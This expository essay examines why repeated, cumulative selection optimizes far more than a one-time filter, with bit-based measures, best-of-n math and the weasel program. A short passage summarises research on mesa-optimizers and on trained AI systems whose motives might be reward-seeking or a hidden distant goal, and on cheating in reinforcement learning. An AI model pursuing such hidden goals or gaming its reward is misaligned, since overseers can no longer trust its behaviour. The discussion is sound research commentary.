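# Repeated Selection, One-Time Filters and What Counts as a Powerful Optimizer

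## Selection, filtering and the claim that repetition matters

Selection is any process that keeps some options and discards others according to how well they meet some standard. An employer sorting job applications selects, and so does a hard winter that kills the foxes with the thinnest coats. Selection can happen just once, but when it repeats, with new options appearing between rounds, it can achieve far more.

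An example with random strings of letters shows the difference between repeated selection and a one-time filter. The target is METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL, a 23-letter line from *Hamlet* that the biologist Richard Dawkins used for this purpose in 1986. If you draw 1,000 random 23-letter strings and keep the one that matches the target in the most places, it will usually have about five letters right. You can then make 1,000 copies of that string, redraw one randomly chosen letter in each, keep the best copy, and repeat. Eighteen or nineteen rounds of copying usually produce the whole line, using about 20,000 strings in all. The best of 20,000 random strings drawn at once would typically have six letters right, and occasionally seven.

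Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, expresses the gap in terms of time. A lock with 23 letter wheels, spun at random once a second, would take about 10²⁵ years to show the target phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the wait drops to about ten minutes, even when the letters have to come right in order. Arthur notes that evolution has no target phrase, and uses the model to ask how long something complicated and unlikely, such as an eye, would take to develop from a simple start, such as a light-sensitive membrane.

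### A filter and an evolving population

The *search space* is the set of options a process could end up with, which in the string example is every string of 23 letters. The *objective* is the ranking or score that determines which options are better, here the number of matching letters. A *round* is one cycle of generating options and selecting among them. *Variation* means producing new options (here, redrawing a letter), and *retention* means keeping earlier gains so that later rounds can build on them (here, copying the winner). A *filter* sorts a given set of options once and generates no new ones.

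Selection bias in a survey is a familiar kind of filter. Before the 1936 US presidential election, the magazine *Literary Digest* posted about 10 million ballot postcards and got nearly 2.4 million back. From these it forecast 54 percent of the vote for Alf Landon and 41 percent for Franklin Roosevelt, who then won 61 percent. Textbooks usually blame the mailing list, which came mostly from telephone directories and car registers and so supposedly over-represented the well-off. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, used a 1937 Gallup survey to show that voters with telephones and cars had also backed Roosevelt, and that most of the error came from differences between those who replied and those who didn't.

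Here the options are the voters on the list, and willingness to post a card serves as the objective, although nobody chose it as one. The filter made the estimate of Roosevelt's share about twenty points too low. It did not change anyone's vote, and it could not have added a voter who was not already on the list.

Natural selection does produce new things. The biologist Richard Lewontin, whom Arthur quotes, gave the standard recipe: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents pass on some of what made them succeed or fail. The search space is the set of possible genomes, and the objective is reproductive success, though nothing in nature tracks it. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes in sex provide variation, inheritance provides retention, and a generation is roughly one round. Every part matters. If long beaks help a finch but its chicks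 don't reliably inherit them, the population's beak length fluctuates instead of settling on the better shape.

### What Demski claimed

The comparison of these two cases comes from a brief aside in *Selection vs Control* (2019), an essay by Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents. Demski describes a selection process as one that can try any element of its search space, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs a single choice. The model case is simulated annealing, an algorithm that makes random changes to a candidate solution, accepts every change that improves it, and accepts fewer and fewer changes that make it worse as the search continues. Demski's most basic example is a filter, "like selection bias in statistics", which has "a limited ability to optimize" because "it allows only one iteration". Natural selection, by contrast, is "an example of much more powerful optimization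 occurring through iteration of selection effects".

The essay does not develop the claim further, and it contains no calculation to support it and no definition of iteration. Demski was instead trying to divide "optimizers" into those that select and those that control (such as a guided missile, which gets only one flight), and admits to having no precise formal statement of that distinction either.

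A debate about learned optimizers had prompted the essay. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training might produce a neural network that itself runs a search, which they call a mesa-optimizer, and what such a network would search for. They defined an optimizer by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap holds water in very well but runs no search, so it is not an optimizer, though the person who designed it is. Demski thought this definition left out too much (plants, for instance, achieve complicated things without any obvious search) and wanted to consider both kinds of optimizer. The filter is among the weakest optimizers of the selecting kind.

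Dawkins and the philosopher Karen Neander had already contrasted single-step with cumulative selection in biology. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, used the distinction to argue against the idea that whatever competes must evolve. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be seen, so the visible stars are a sample biased in favour of the long-lived. But a long-burning star does not pass its longevity on to other stars. Nobody should expect stars to contain intricate machinery that seems designed to save fuel, since that would take far more selection than "a once-off winnowing".

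Yudkowsky's requirements for cumulative selection include many iterations, but also replication, variation, a lasting link between traits and reproduction, and very faithful inheritance. Companies compete, fail and occasionally create spin-offs, but a spin-off's own spin-off may have little in common with the original firm. If the resemblance is gone after four generations, no more than four generations of selection can accumulate, however long the competition continues.

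One commenter objected that a single step of selection can have dramatic results. If one self-copying machine among many loses its off-switch through a copying error, its descendants could overrun everything without becoming any more complex. This seems right, so "powerful" in Demski's sentence has to mean able to reach options that score high and would hardly ever turn up by chance, rather than able to cause large consequences.

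### Three readings of "only one iteration"

Demski's sentence mentions only one item from Yudkowsky's list, iteration. Natural selection has every item on the list, so the example cannot show which one matters. A reader commenting on *Selection vs Control* noticed that natural selection also fits Demski's description of a selection process rather badly. In the description, the process can try any option at will, but natural selection can only modify what already exists. How good a new variant is also depends a great deal on what evolved before it, whereas the description says that earlier choices should not affect an option's quality. Demski's essay had partly answered the first objection by arguing that a search confined to small changes is still a search, but over a shorter list. Even so, iteration in simulated annealing and iteration in evolution are not obviously the same thing.

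The claim could mean any of the following:

- A selection process is stronger the more rounds it has.
- It is stronger if the rounds influence each other, so that what wins in one round affects what the next round has to choose from.
- It is stronger if it gains more for each option it tries.

The most literal version of the claim is that the number of rounds matters. A survey has one round, and evolution has had an enormous number. By this count, someone who draws 1,000 new random strings every day and keeps the best so far is iterating just as much as someone who copies and alters yesterday's winner. It is also unclear what counts as a round. The *Literary Digest* in effect sorted the electorate twice, first by its mailing list and then by people's willingness to reply, without producing any new voters in between. Another commenter on *Selection vs Control* pointed out that some optimizers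 do not iterate at all. For a suitably smooth, bowl-shaped function, a program can derive the formula for the slope and solve for the point where it is zero. This is a fair objection to including iteration in the definition of optimization, but not to the narrower claim about selection, because such a program never compares one tried option with another.

If influence between rounds is what matters, the daily batches and the altered copies belong in different classes. *Repeated selection* is any process with more than one round, so it covers both. *Cumulative selection* is repeated selection in which the result of one round changes what later rounds are likely to generate, so it covers only the copies. Yudkowsky's companies go through many rounds but don't inherit enough from one to the next. Arthur also requires memory, along with variation and differences in how long states persist, but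 shows that a population is not strictly necessary, using the example of a single lottery ticket on which someone rubs out the wrong numbers, fills in new ones and keeps the right ones.

The remaining version of the claim is about efficiency, and it starts from the measure of optimization that Demski borrowed. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures how small a target a process hits. The measure takes the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one, and each halving of that share adds one bit. It ignores how the process got there, so a filter that went through a quadrillion options and a cumulative process that went through a thousand get the same score if they arrive at the same outcome. One commenter on the essay objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. Another, much later, proposed separating "power", the effect on the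 world, from "effort", which is roughly the number of rounds times the resources each one uses. Under that distinction, a filter might be limited only in the sense of being wasteful.

Hiring illustrates how wasteful selection can be. In *Selection Has a Quality Ceiling*, John Wentworth (2021) imagines a test that half of all people pass. Each further independent requirement of the same difficulty halves the pool again, so finding one person who meets *k* requirements takes about 2ᵏ candidates. In a world of some ten billion people, 34 such requirements would leave fewer than one person on average. Training somebody in *k* separate skills should take time roughly proportional to *k*, if anyone knows how to do the training, though Wentworth concedes that schools and companies mostly do not. A commenter replied that selection is far easier to run in parallel than training. Thousands of applicants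 can take the same test at once, while training is nearly always done one person at a time. A process can therefore gain little per option tried but a lot per hour or per dollar, or the reverse.

All three readings give the same answer in the string example, because the copying procedure has more rounds, starts each round from the last winner, and gets further with the same 20,000 strings. They can give different answers for other processes.

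### What people infer from the answer

People usually care how strong a selection process is because they want to know how finely tuned its products are likely to be, and what those products may be tuned for.

Yudkowsky argues that companies have elaborate internal arrangements because people design them deliberately, not because the market evolved them. Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, so the survivors should look more competent than average, but this filter adds only a handful of bits to the designers' work. Anyone who mistakes the filter for an evolutionary process will expect fine adaptation to survival where there is only a planner's guess that has not failed yet.

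It is hard to tell what a product is tuned for, even when the process behind it is clearly strong. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. Evolution, roughly speaking, selected humans for passing on their genes, but it produced brains with aims of their own, some of which lead people to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues also give a toy example from machine learning, in which an agent learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training score is the same either way.

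Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) apply selection reasoning to current AI systems in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They start from the principle that a trained system should end up with whatever internal patterns lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. In their model, several quite different motivations meet this condition about equally well. A system might want reward itself, want a distant goal that doing well in training helps it reach, or run on a patchwork of habits that together score high. They limit the inference by considering how strong the selection was, and do not expect even dangerously capable systems to behave in the highest-scoring way possible, because the behaviour "won't have been optimized arbitrarily hard". They suggest that many models probably finish reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever behaviour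 earned a high score) without adopting certain ways of cheating that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them during training.

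## What one round of selection can achieve

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization lets us calculate how limited a one-time filter is. The optimization from a single round grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so each doubling of the options adds the same small amount.

### Measuring a result in bits

The simplest version of the measure, which takes a share of all possible outcomes, treats every outcome as equally likely. The general version uses a *baseline distribution*, which is how likely each outcome would be if no selection took place. The *bits of optimization* are the negative base-2 logarithm of the baseline probability of doing at least as well as the outcome reached:

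bits(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023) gives the example of a process that reaches the second best of eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely under the baseline, the chance of doing at least that well is 2 in 8, or 1/4, so the process scores 2 bits. Reaching the best outcome would score 3 bits, and reaching the worst would score 0 because every outcome is at least that good.

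Logarithms keep the numbers manageable. In his earlier essay *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky equates 20 bits with hitting a one-in-a-million target, and a working car is a far smaller target among all the ways to arrange its atoms. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. Each of Wentworth's hiring requirements halves the pool of candidates, which is worth one bit, so 34 of them are worth 34 bits.

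### The yield of one round

Suppose a filter takes N independent draws from the baseline and keeps the best. To see how good the winner is, imagine making one more draw. Any of the N + 1 draws is as likely as any other to be the best of them all, so the extra draw beats the winner with probability 1/(N + 1). That is also the average baseline probability of doing at least as well as the winner, and it corresponds to log₂(N + 1) bits. Unless N is tiny, this is practically log₂ N. (Averaging the bits themselves, rather than the probability, adds about 0.8 to the result for any large N.)

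The filter gives 9.97 bits with 1,000 draws and 10.97 with 2,000. Each doubling of the number of draws adds one bit, so the tenth bit takes about 500 extra draws and the twentieth about 500,000.

Researchers who select among the outputs of language models usually report a different number for the same procedure, which they call best-of-n. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a process has moved the whole distribution of outcomes away from the baseline. For each outcome, it takes the logarithm of how many times likelier that outcome has become, and then averages over the outcomes that the new process produces. For best-of-n the usual formula is

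ln n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For n = 1,000 this gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, or 8.52 bits, which is almost a bit and a half less than 9.97.

The gap comes from winners that are not quite at the top. Let *u* be an outcome's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, scaled so that a baseline draw is equally likely to land anywhere in between. The best of n draws falls below *u* only if all n do, which has probability *u*ⁿ. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the likelihood of an outcome at rank *u* by the derivative of *u*ⁿ, which is n*u*ⁿ⁻¹. This factor is n at the very top, where its logarithm is ln n, and smaller further down. Averaging its logarithm over all winners gives ln n − (n − 1)/n.

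OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) compares best-of-n sampling with a process that draws until an outcome lands in a chosen subset. The divergence of that process is the negative logarithm of the subset's probability, so a process that returned only outcomes from the top thousandth would have a divergence of 9.97 bits. With best-of-1,000, about 37 percent of the time none of the draws comes from the top thousandth, and the winner comes from below it. Its divergence is 8.52 bits, which measures how much the odds have shifted across all outcomes, while 9.97 bits describes how rare the winner's quality typically is.

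Both numbers rest on the assumption that practically all the draws are different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the divergence formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The best of 1,000 draws is almost certainly the better output, but that output already had a one-in-two chance, so the true divergence is 1 bit and can never go higher. The formula is close to exact when n is small enough that the same output is unlikely to come up twice. Mroueh extended the upper limit to more general settings, including continuous outcomes, in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). The bits measure has the same ceiling, since no number of draws can score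 more bits than the best available option.

By either count, a filter can't achieve large amounts of optimization in practice. OpenAI calculates that reaching a divergence of 10 nats, or about 14 bits, takes roughly 60,000 draws, and concludes that best-of-n suits only a small amount of optimization.

### From bits to quality

Bits measure how rare a result is, but an employer or a breeder wants to know how good it is, which depends on how quality varies among the options. Many traits follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected best of n draws from a normal distribution as (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean, for n from 2 to 100 million. The first four rows below use this formula, and the last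 uses a numerical calculation from Gwern Branwen's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

| Draws | Bits (log₂ N) | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| 10 billion | 33.2 | 6.4 |

When draws come from a bell curve, quality grows even more slowly than bits. Going from a thousand draws to a million doubles the bits but raises the expected best by only 50%. The expected best of N draws is less than √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean.

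These figures also assume that the filter measures true quality exactly. Most filters rank options by a score that only partly reflects it, such as an exam result. If score and quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, the top scorer's expected quality is *r* times the figure in the table. With a correlation of 0.5, the top scorer out of 1,000 is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, not 3.2. Reaching 3.2 with the same score would take over ten billion candidates.

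Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which uses data from 2016 and 2017, estimates how much selecting among embryos could raise IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the person with the highest IQ out of ten random people should be about 23 points above average. Selecting by a genetic score that explains a third of the variation in IQ, a correlation of about 0.58, reduces that gain to 13 points. Embryos from the same two parents have about half the genetic variance of unrelated people, which reduces the gain further to roughly 9 points, Branwen's upper limit for choosing the top embryo out of ten.

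With a noisy score, the top scorer also becomes less likely to be the best option as the pool grows. In Branwen's simulations, the score had to correlate with true quality at about 0.78 for the top scorer to have an even chance of being the best of ten candidates, and at about 0.91 for a hundred. Among a million candidates, the top scorer is hardly ever the best, even at a correlation of 0.95. The top scorer's average quality still rises as the pool grows, so selection remains useful even though the winner may not be the best option.

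Real scores can behave worse than the bell-curve model predicts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed scoring model in place of human judges and trained a second model to predict its scores. Selecting too hard on the second model's scores could make the first model's scores fall. This cannot happen in the bell-curve model as long as the correlation is positive, because more selection always helps at least a little.

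How much one round of selection can achieve depends heavily on whether quality follows a bell curve. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common. Branwen compares the best of 10,000 draws from a standard bell curve, which averages 3.85, with the best of 10,000 from a log-normal distribution (one where the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve), which averages 49.7. The second figure is about 22 standard deviations above the log-normal's mean, although both filters apply the same 13 bits of selection. Where quality is heavy-tailed, as people often suppose it is for start-up companies, one round of selection can produce very large gains.

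If the heavy tail is in the score's errors, more selection may achieve nothing. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* shows that a process can then reach arbitrarily high scores with almost no gain in true value. This happens because an extremely high score is much more likely to come from a very large error than from very high quality. When the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, more selection can raise true value without limit. So someone who knows only how many options a filter went through can say little about how good the winner is.

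### When a filter is enough

A filter works well if good options are common. If one option in a hundred is good enough, 300 draws have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. A cleverer search helps only if each draw takes a lot of time or resources. More selection may also add little value in such cases. A commenter on Armstrong's essay about the measure (discussed below) imagined a problem where half of all solutions achieve at least 99 percent of the possible value. One bit of selection is enough to find such a solution, and a hundred more bits can add at most the last 1 percent.

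The alternative is to make an enormous number of draws, but the selection achieved grows only with the logarithm of that number. Arthur works this out for the letter wheels. A billion random tries can be expected to find a specified sequence of about 6 letters. A billion searchers making a billion tries each, a quintillion in all, could find one of about 12. Specifying each letter takes 4.7 bits, so the 23-letter line from *Hamlet* needs 108 bits, while a quintillion tries provide about 60.

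(Arthur's count is stricter than the count of matching letters in the earlier example, where any positions would do. By that looser standard, the best of a quintillion random 23-letter strings would typically have 16 letters right.)

Arthur applies the argument to Gaia, the idea that life and its environment form a system that regulates conditions on Earth. Natural selection seems unable to explain such a system, since there is only one Earth and it has no offspring. The "lucky Gaia" explanation is that the universe is old and has so many planets that a self-regulating one was bound to arise somewhere. The Milky Way has roughly 10¹² stars, with at least one planet each on average. But in Arthur's model a trillion tries match only about eight letters, and a planet-wide network of chemical and biological cycles is surely more complicated than eight letters. Arthur concludes that an explanation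 has to "beat the log", and mentions three that might. There may be many ways for a planet to regulate itself, planets may tend to drift into such states, or cumulative selection may be at work on a single planet.

This is a good argument against treating a large number as decisive, but a weaker argument that Gaia could not be luck. A trillion planets supply 40 bits, and whether that is enough depends on how rare self-regulation would be on a planet left to chance, which Arthur does not estimate. Two of Arthur's own alternatives imply that it might not be very rare. There are also other galaxies, and if observers can arise only on well-regulated planets, they will find themselves on one however few there are. Ten billion times as many planets would add only 33 bits, but in an infinite universe there is no limit to what this filter could produce.

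### Objections to the measure

Everything so far depends on the baseline, and people can reasonably disagree about what it should be. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky compares a Toyota Corolla first with random arrangements of its atoms and then with other working vehicles that the same atoms could form. The car is extraordinary by the first comparison and much less remarkable by the second. Adding useless options to the search space also makes a result look more impressive. The line from *Hamlet* is worth 108 bits against a baseline of random letters, but 153 bits against random keystrokes on a 100-character keyboard.

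*Measuring Optimization Power* offers a principled baseline, the probabilities that would hold if no optimization were going on. Demski later called this baseline "rather artificial", in a passage that a commenter quotes under *Optimisation Measures* (2023), by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel. Demski's example, taken from Yudkowsky, is a friend who drives you to the airport through an unfamiliar city. You can predict that you will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. The baseline for the friend's skill is presumably a driver who turns at random. To construct it, you have to keep everything else you know about the city but forget that your friend is trying to get to the airport. Demski doubts that there is a general way to do this without already recognizing agents.

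For a filter, I would expect little argument over the baseline; it is simply the pool that the options came from.

 The difficulty is greater for evolution, where it is much less clear what would have happened without selection.

Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, also objects that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how much better it is than another. He writes that an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, "is not one to fear". A commenter replied that this is a strength of the measure, because it shows that the problem leaves little room for improvement.

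MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give a case where the omission leads to the wrong ranking. Three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, and another gives an even chance of the best or the worst. The safe action has the higher expected value, 3 against 2, but it scores 0.58 bits, while the gamble scores 0.79 on average. Doing nothing also gets a positive score, since a single random draw from many possible outcomes scores about 1.4 bits on average.

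They looked for a better measure, one based on values, and listed properties it should have. For example, it should be zero if expected value has not changed, rise whenever expected value does, and not depend on the units of value. They proved that any measure with all six of their formal properties is just expected value on an adjusted scale, so it adds no new information. Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up one property, the rule that the score for a mixture of results is the average of their separate scores. Garrabrant's version scores a process by the smallest divergence from the baseline that would have produced an equally good result on average. For a filter, it is simpler to report bits and quality separately, as in the table above.

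The objection that matters most for Demski's claim is about time and resources. An early commenter on *Optimization* noted that if you ignore time, resources and the number of options tried, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search. Trying every option and keeping the best is a filter, and it earns the highest possible score. In the discussion under his own essay, Armstrong answered that the outcome already reflects these limits. If an AI has one year to produce something and uses it on an exhaustive search that would take far longer, it achieves nothing and scores accordingly. The critic replied that ten minutes of exhaustive search would then get one score and ten years another. Armstrong accepted this and said that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and available time, and not to an algorithm in the abstract.

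That reply defends the measure but doesn't justify using it to compare kinds of process. A filter with enough time and hardware can match any score, so a score can't show whether filtering is a weaker method than evolution. Another commenter there described two puzzles with the same chance of success by random guessing. In the first, the solver must find the number that, added to *x*, makes *z*. In the second, the solver must find a combination of true and false values that gives a complicated logical formula the required result. A correct answer earns the same number of bits in both, but subtraction solves the first immediately, while the second is a classic hard problem in computer science.

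A filter needs about 2ᵇ draws to gain *b* bits, whatever the problem, while other processes may need far fewer. With 20,000 strings, a filter gains about 14 bits towards the line from *Hamlet*, while the copying procedure gains all 108. A filter would need more than 10³² strings to gain all 108.

Yudkowsky had already suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, and defined intelligence as "efficient optimization". But this ratio can mislead, because the first bits always require few options. A filter that picks the better of two options gains log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. That is 0.8 bits per option, nearly 150 times the copying procedure's rate. A fair comparison either fixes the number of options tried and compares the bits each process gains, or fixes the result and compares the number of options each process needs. The claim that a filter is weak is true only when the strength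 of selection is stated relative to the number of options tried.

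## How building on earlier results speeds up a search

A search that builds on its earlier results can sometimes gain *b* bits with a number of draws roughly proportional to *b*, while a filter needs about 2ᵇ. This saving is possible only if partly right options score better than entirely wrong ones.

### The weasel program

The 23-letter line used so far leaves out the spaces. Dawkins's original program used the target METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters with the spaces, and allowed 27 symbols in each position. Like the copying procedure described earlier, it started with a random string, copied it many times, kept the copy closest to the target and repeated the process with that copy, but each character of each copy had its own small chance of an error.

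Dawkins reported three runs, which took 43, 64 and 41 rounds. The first finished in about half an hour. There are about 10⁴⁰ possible strings, and he estimated that the same computer would need around 10³⁰ years to find the phrase by drawing strings at random.

He did not say how many copies he made per round or how often errors occurred. A short reconstruction in *The “Weasel” Saga* by Wesley Elsberry, who works in biology and computer science, makes 250 copies per round and gives each character a 1-in-27 chance of being redrawn. His sample run took 41 rounds and 10,250 strings. The High Altitude Observatory's teaching page, *The power of Natural Selection*, uses ten copies per round, a 1 percent error rate and a 23-character version of the phrase. Its run took 1,240 rounds and 12,400 strings. The second run had thirty times as many rounds as the first but tried a similar number of strings,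 so the number of rounds is a poor measure of the work involved.

In Elsberry's version of the program, any character can change at any time, even one that is already right, and most changes do harm. By his formula, when 24 of the 28 characters are right, a copy has on average 0.85 fewer right characters than its parent. But about 105 of the 250 copies keep all 24, and one of these that also gains a 25th is enough for the program to advance. This happens in a little over 40 percent of rounds. At an error rate of 100 percent, every copy is a new random string, so the program becomes plain random search.

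Dawkins wrote the weasel program to answer people who think that Darwinism explains living things by chance. They calculate, for instance, the odds against a haemoglobin molecule assembling itself in one go. One of its four chains has 146 links, each of 20 possible kinds, so there are about 10¹⁹⁰ possible arrangements. The program shows why such a number is mostly irrelevant to a process that keeps partial successes.

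Dawkins called his weasel program a misleading model of evolution in important ways, mainly because it selects offspring by their resemblance to a distant target, whereas natural selection favours whatever survives and reproduces now. His next program had no target phrase. It drew branching figures from nine numerical "genes", and a person picked one figure from each batch to breed from.

### Search times in Arthur's model

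The weasel program is awkward to analyse because right letters can be lost again, so the basic version of Arthur's model keeps every right letter fixed. The target has *L* letters, each drawn from an alphabet of *b* letters. On each try, the model redraws each wrong letter with probability *μ*, and a redrawn letter is right with probability 1/*b*, so the chance of correcting a given wrong letter is *p* = *μ*/*b*. For the lock with 23 letter wheels, which spins every wrong wheel once a second, *μ* is 1 and *p* is 1/26.

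If the search keeps nothing from earlier tries, all the letters must be right on the same try. The chance of that is 1 in *b*ᴸ, so the average wait is *b*ᴸ tries. For the lock, that is 26²³ seconds, or the 10²⁵ years mentioned earlier.

Now suppose that the search keeps right letters, but only if they come right in order from left to right. The first letter takes 1/*p* tries on average. When it comes right, there is a chance *p* that the next letter happens to be right already, and otherwise the wait starts again. Each later letter therefore adds (1 − *p*)/*p* tries, and the total is

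*L*/*p* − (*L* − 1)

which is 26 + 22 × 25 = 576 seconds for the lock, or just under ten minutes.

If the letters can come right in any order, the search is faster still. With *d* letters wrong, each has a chance *p* of coming right on the next try, so the next success takes about 1/(*dp*) tries. The early letters come quickly because there are so many chances to get one, and the last letter takes the full 1/*p*. Adding up the waits gives (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*L*)/*p*, which is close to

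(ln *L* + 0.58)/*p*

For the lock this is 97 seconds, and the last wheel alone accounts for 26 of them.

These formulas give the following average times for targets of different lengths, at one try per second:

| Letters in the target | Nothing kept | Kept in order | Kept in any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 months | 2.1 minutes | 57 seconds |
| 23 | 10²⁵ years | 9.6 minutes | 97 seconds |
| 100 | 10¹³⁴ years | 42 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
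| 1,000 | 10¹⁴⁰⁷ years | 6.9 hours | 3.2 minutes |

Adding one letter to the target multiplies the first wait by 26 but adds only 25 seconds to the second wait. In the last column, doubling the target's length adds 18 seconds.

Arthur explains the difference between the two cumulative searches with a word ladder, a puzzle in which you change one letter at a time and every step must be a real word. HEAD can become TAIL by way of HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL. In biology, a real word corresponds to an organism that can survive. Among problems that have a route, the in-order formula describes the worst case, where only one sequence of changes works, and the any-order formula describes the best case, where every sequence works. Most real problems with a route should fall in between.

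Rare variation slows these searches, but the time they take still does not grow exponentially with the length of the target. If each wrong wheel has only a one-in-a-million chance of spinning in any second, the in-order search takes about 19 years instead of ten minutes. For very short targets, though, random guessing can be faster than a cumulative search with slow variation. With a four-letter alphabet and a 10 percent chance of redrawing each wrong letter, a search that keeps right letters in any order finds a three-letter target in about 73 tries, while guessing all three letters afresh each time takes 64. For a four-letter target, the cumulative search takes about 83 tries and guessing takes 256.

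The any-order result is older than this model. Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, derived a more exact version, which gives 95 seconds for the lock. They were answering the claim that evolution has not had enough time. People who make that claim assume in effect that all the necessary genes must improve in the same round, so that each failure means starting from nothing. Wilf and Ewens point out that a population keeps a better gene for eye function when a better gene for liver function appears.

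A search is faster when it builds on earlier results. For example, if each of 20,000 genes has a 1-in-40 chance per round of a favourable mutation, improving them all in the same round would take 40²⁰⁰⁰⁰ rounds on average, a number with more than 32,000 digits. If the population keeps each improvement, about 400 rounds are enough.

Wilf and Ewens's 1-in-40 figure is a rate per year for a population with a million births a year. Taken literally, their example has a species improving every one of its genes in four centuries, which no real species could do. They acknowledge that many favourable mutations die out by chance, and their model also leaves out the time a successful gene takes to spread. The calculation counters the claim that the wait must be astronomically long, but it doesn't estimate how long evolution takes.

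### Why the costs add up instead of multiplying

The same arithmetic applies to any search that can stop partway and continue from there. Suppose a search must pass *k* stages to reach its target, and a draw that has passed the earlier stages has a chance *q* of passing the next one. The chance of passing them all in one go is *q*ᵏ, so a search that keeps nothing needs about (1/*q*)ᵏ tries. A search that can resume from the last stage it passed needs about 1/*q* tries per stage, or *k*/*q* altogether. For the lock, this reduces the number of tries from about 26²³ to about 23 × 26, or 598.

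A target of *B* bits split into stages of *s* bits each takes about (*B*/*s*) × 2ˢ tries. The 108 bits of the *Hamlet* line take about 600 tries in one-letter stages of 4.7 bits, and about 11,000 in stages of 10 bits. Stages of about 1.4 bits, each with a 37 percent chance of success per try, would need the fewest tries, some 200 in total. Smaller stages need more tries because there are so many of them. A designer of a simulation can choose the stages, but in most searches the problem determines where partial success is possible.

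The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, made the same three-way comparison in 1952. In *Design for a Brain* he asked how a nervous system with a vast number of parts could ever settle into a stable arrangement. He imagined 1,000 variables, each with an even chance of becoming stable in any second. If they must all do so in the same second, the wait is about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If they can settle one after another, it is about half an hour, and if they settle independently, about 11 seconds. (Ashby gives eight minutes and half a second for the last two, which is too low, but the comparison hardly changes.)

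His physical example is a crystal growing in a solution. Even the smallest visible crystal contains billions of molecules, which would never all fall into place at once. But once a crystal has started to form, a single molecule can join it, whatever the other molecules in the solution are doing.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

Engineers use this arithmetic to estimate the probability of rare failures. If a failure has a one-in-a-billion chance, a plain simulation would need billions of runs to produce it even a few times. With *multilevel splitting*, engineers instead set up a series of levels between an ordinary outcome and the failure, estimate the chance of getting from each level to the next, and multiply these chances to get the probability of the failure.

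*Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) studies a version of multilevel splitting that sets its levels as it runs. The algorithm scores a set of simulated cases by how close they come to the failure and discards a fixed number of the lowest-scoring ones. It replaces each discarded case with a new one, drawn at random from all possible outcomes that score higher than the discarded cases. It repeats this until every case has passed the final threshold. Each round keeps a known fraction of the cases, and the product of these fractions estimates the probability of failure.

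To estimate a one-in-a-billion probability with a typical error of 10 percent, plain simulation takes about 100 billion runs. By the formula that Bréhier and colleagues derive, splitting takes about 45,000 draws, plus the work of sorting the cases. The levels must not be too far apart or too close together. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), which uses fixed levels to study failures in networks, warns that a small chance of passing each stage makes the estimate erratic, while a large chance means going through many stages.

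Splitting is a selection process as well as a method of estimation, so it can be compared with a filter in bits. By the log₂ N rule, a single batch of 1,000 trials gives about 10 bits. If the same trials are divided into 100 rounds of ten, each round gives about 3.3 bits, provided that every round after the first can draw new samples from the outcomes at least as good as the last winner. The 100 rounds then give about 332 bits in total.

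If every round drew from the original distribution, the 100 rounds would be equivalent to a single batch of 1,000 and would yield 10 bits. The other 322 bits come from later rounds drawing from a distribution that earlier rounds have changed.

That change requires the process, by the fiftieth round, to produce typical examples of outcomes that a random draw would reach once in 10⁵⁰ tries. Drawing from the original distribution and discarding the failures would take about 10⁵⁰ tries for each example, which would eliminate the advantage. Bréhier and colleagues call their assumption that such examples can be drawn "a severe limitation, from a practical viewpoint".

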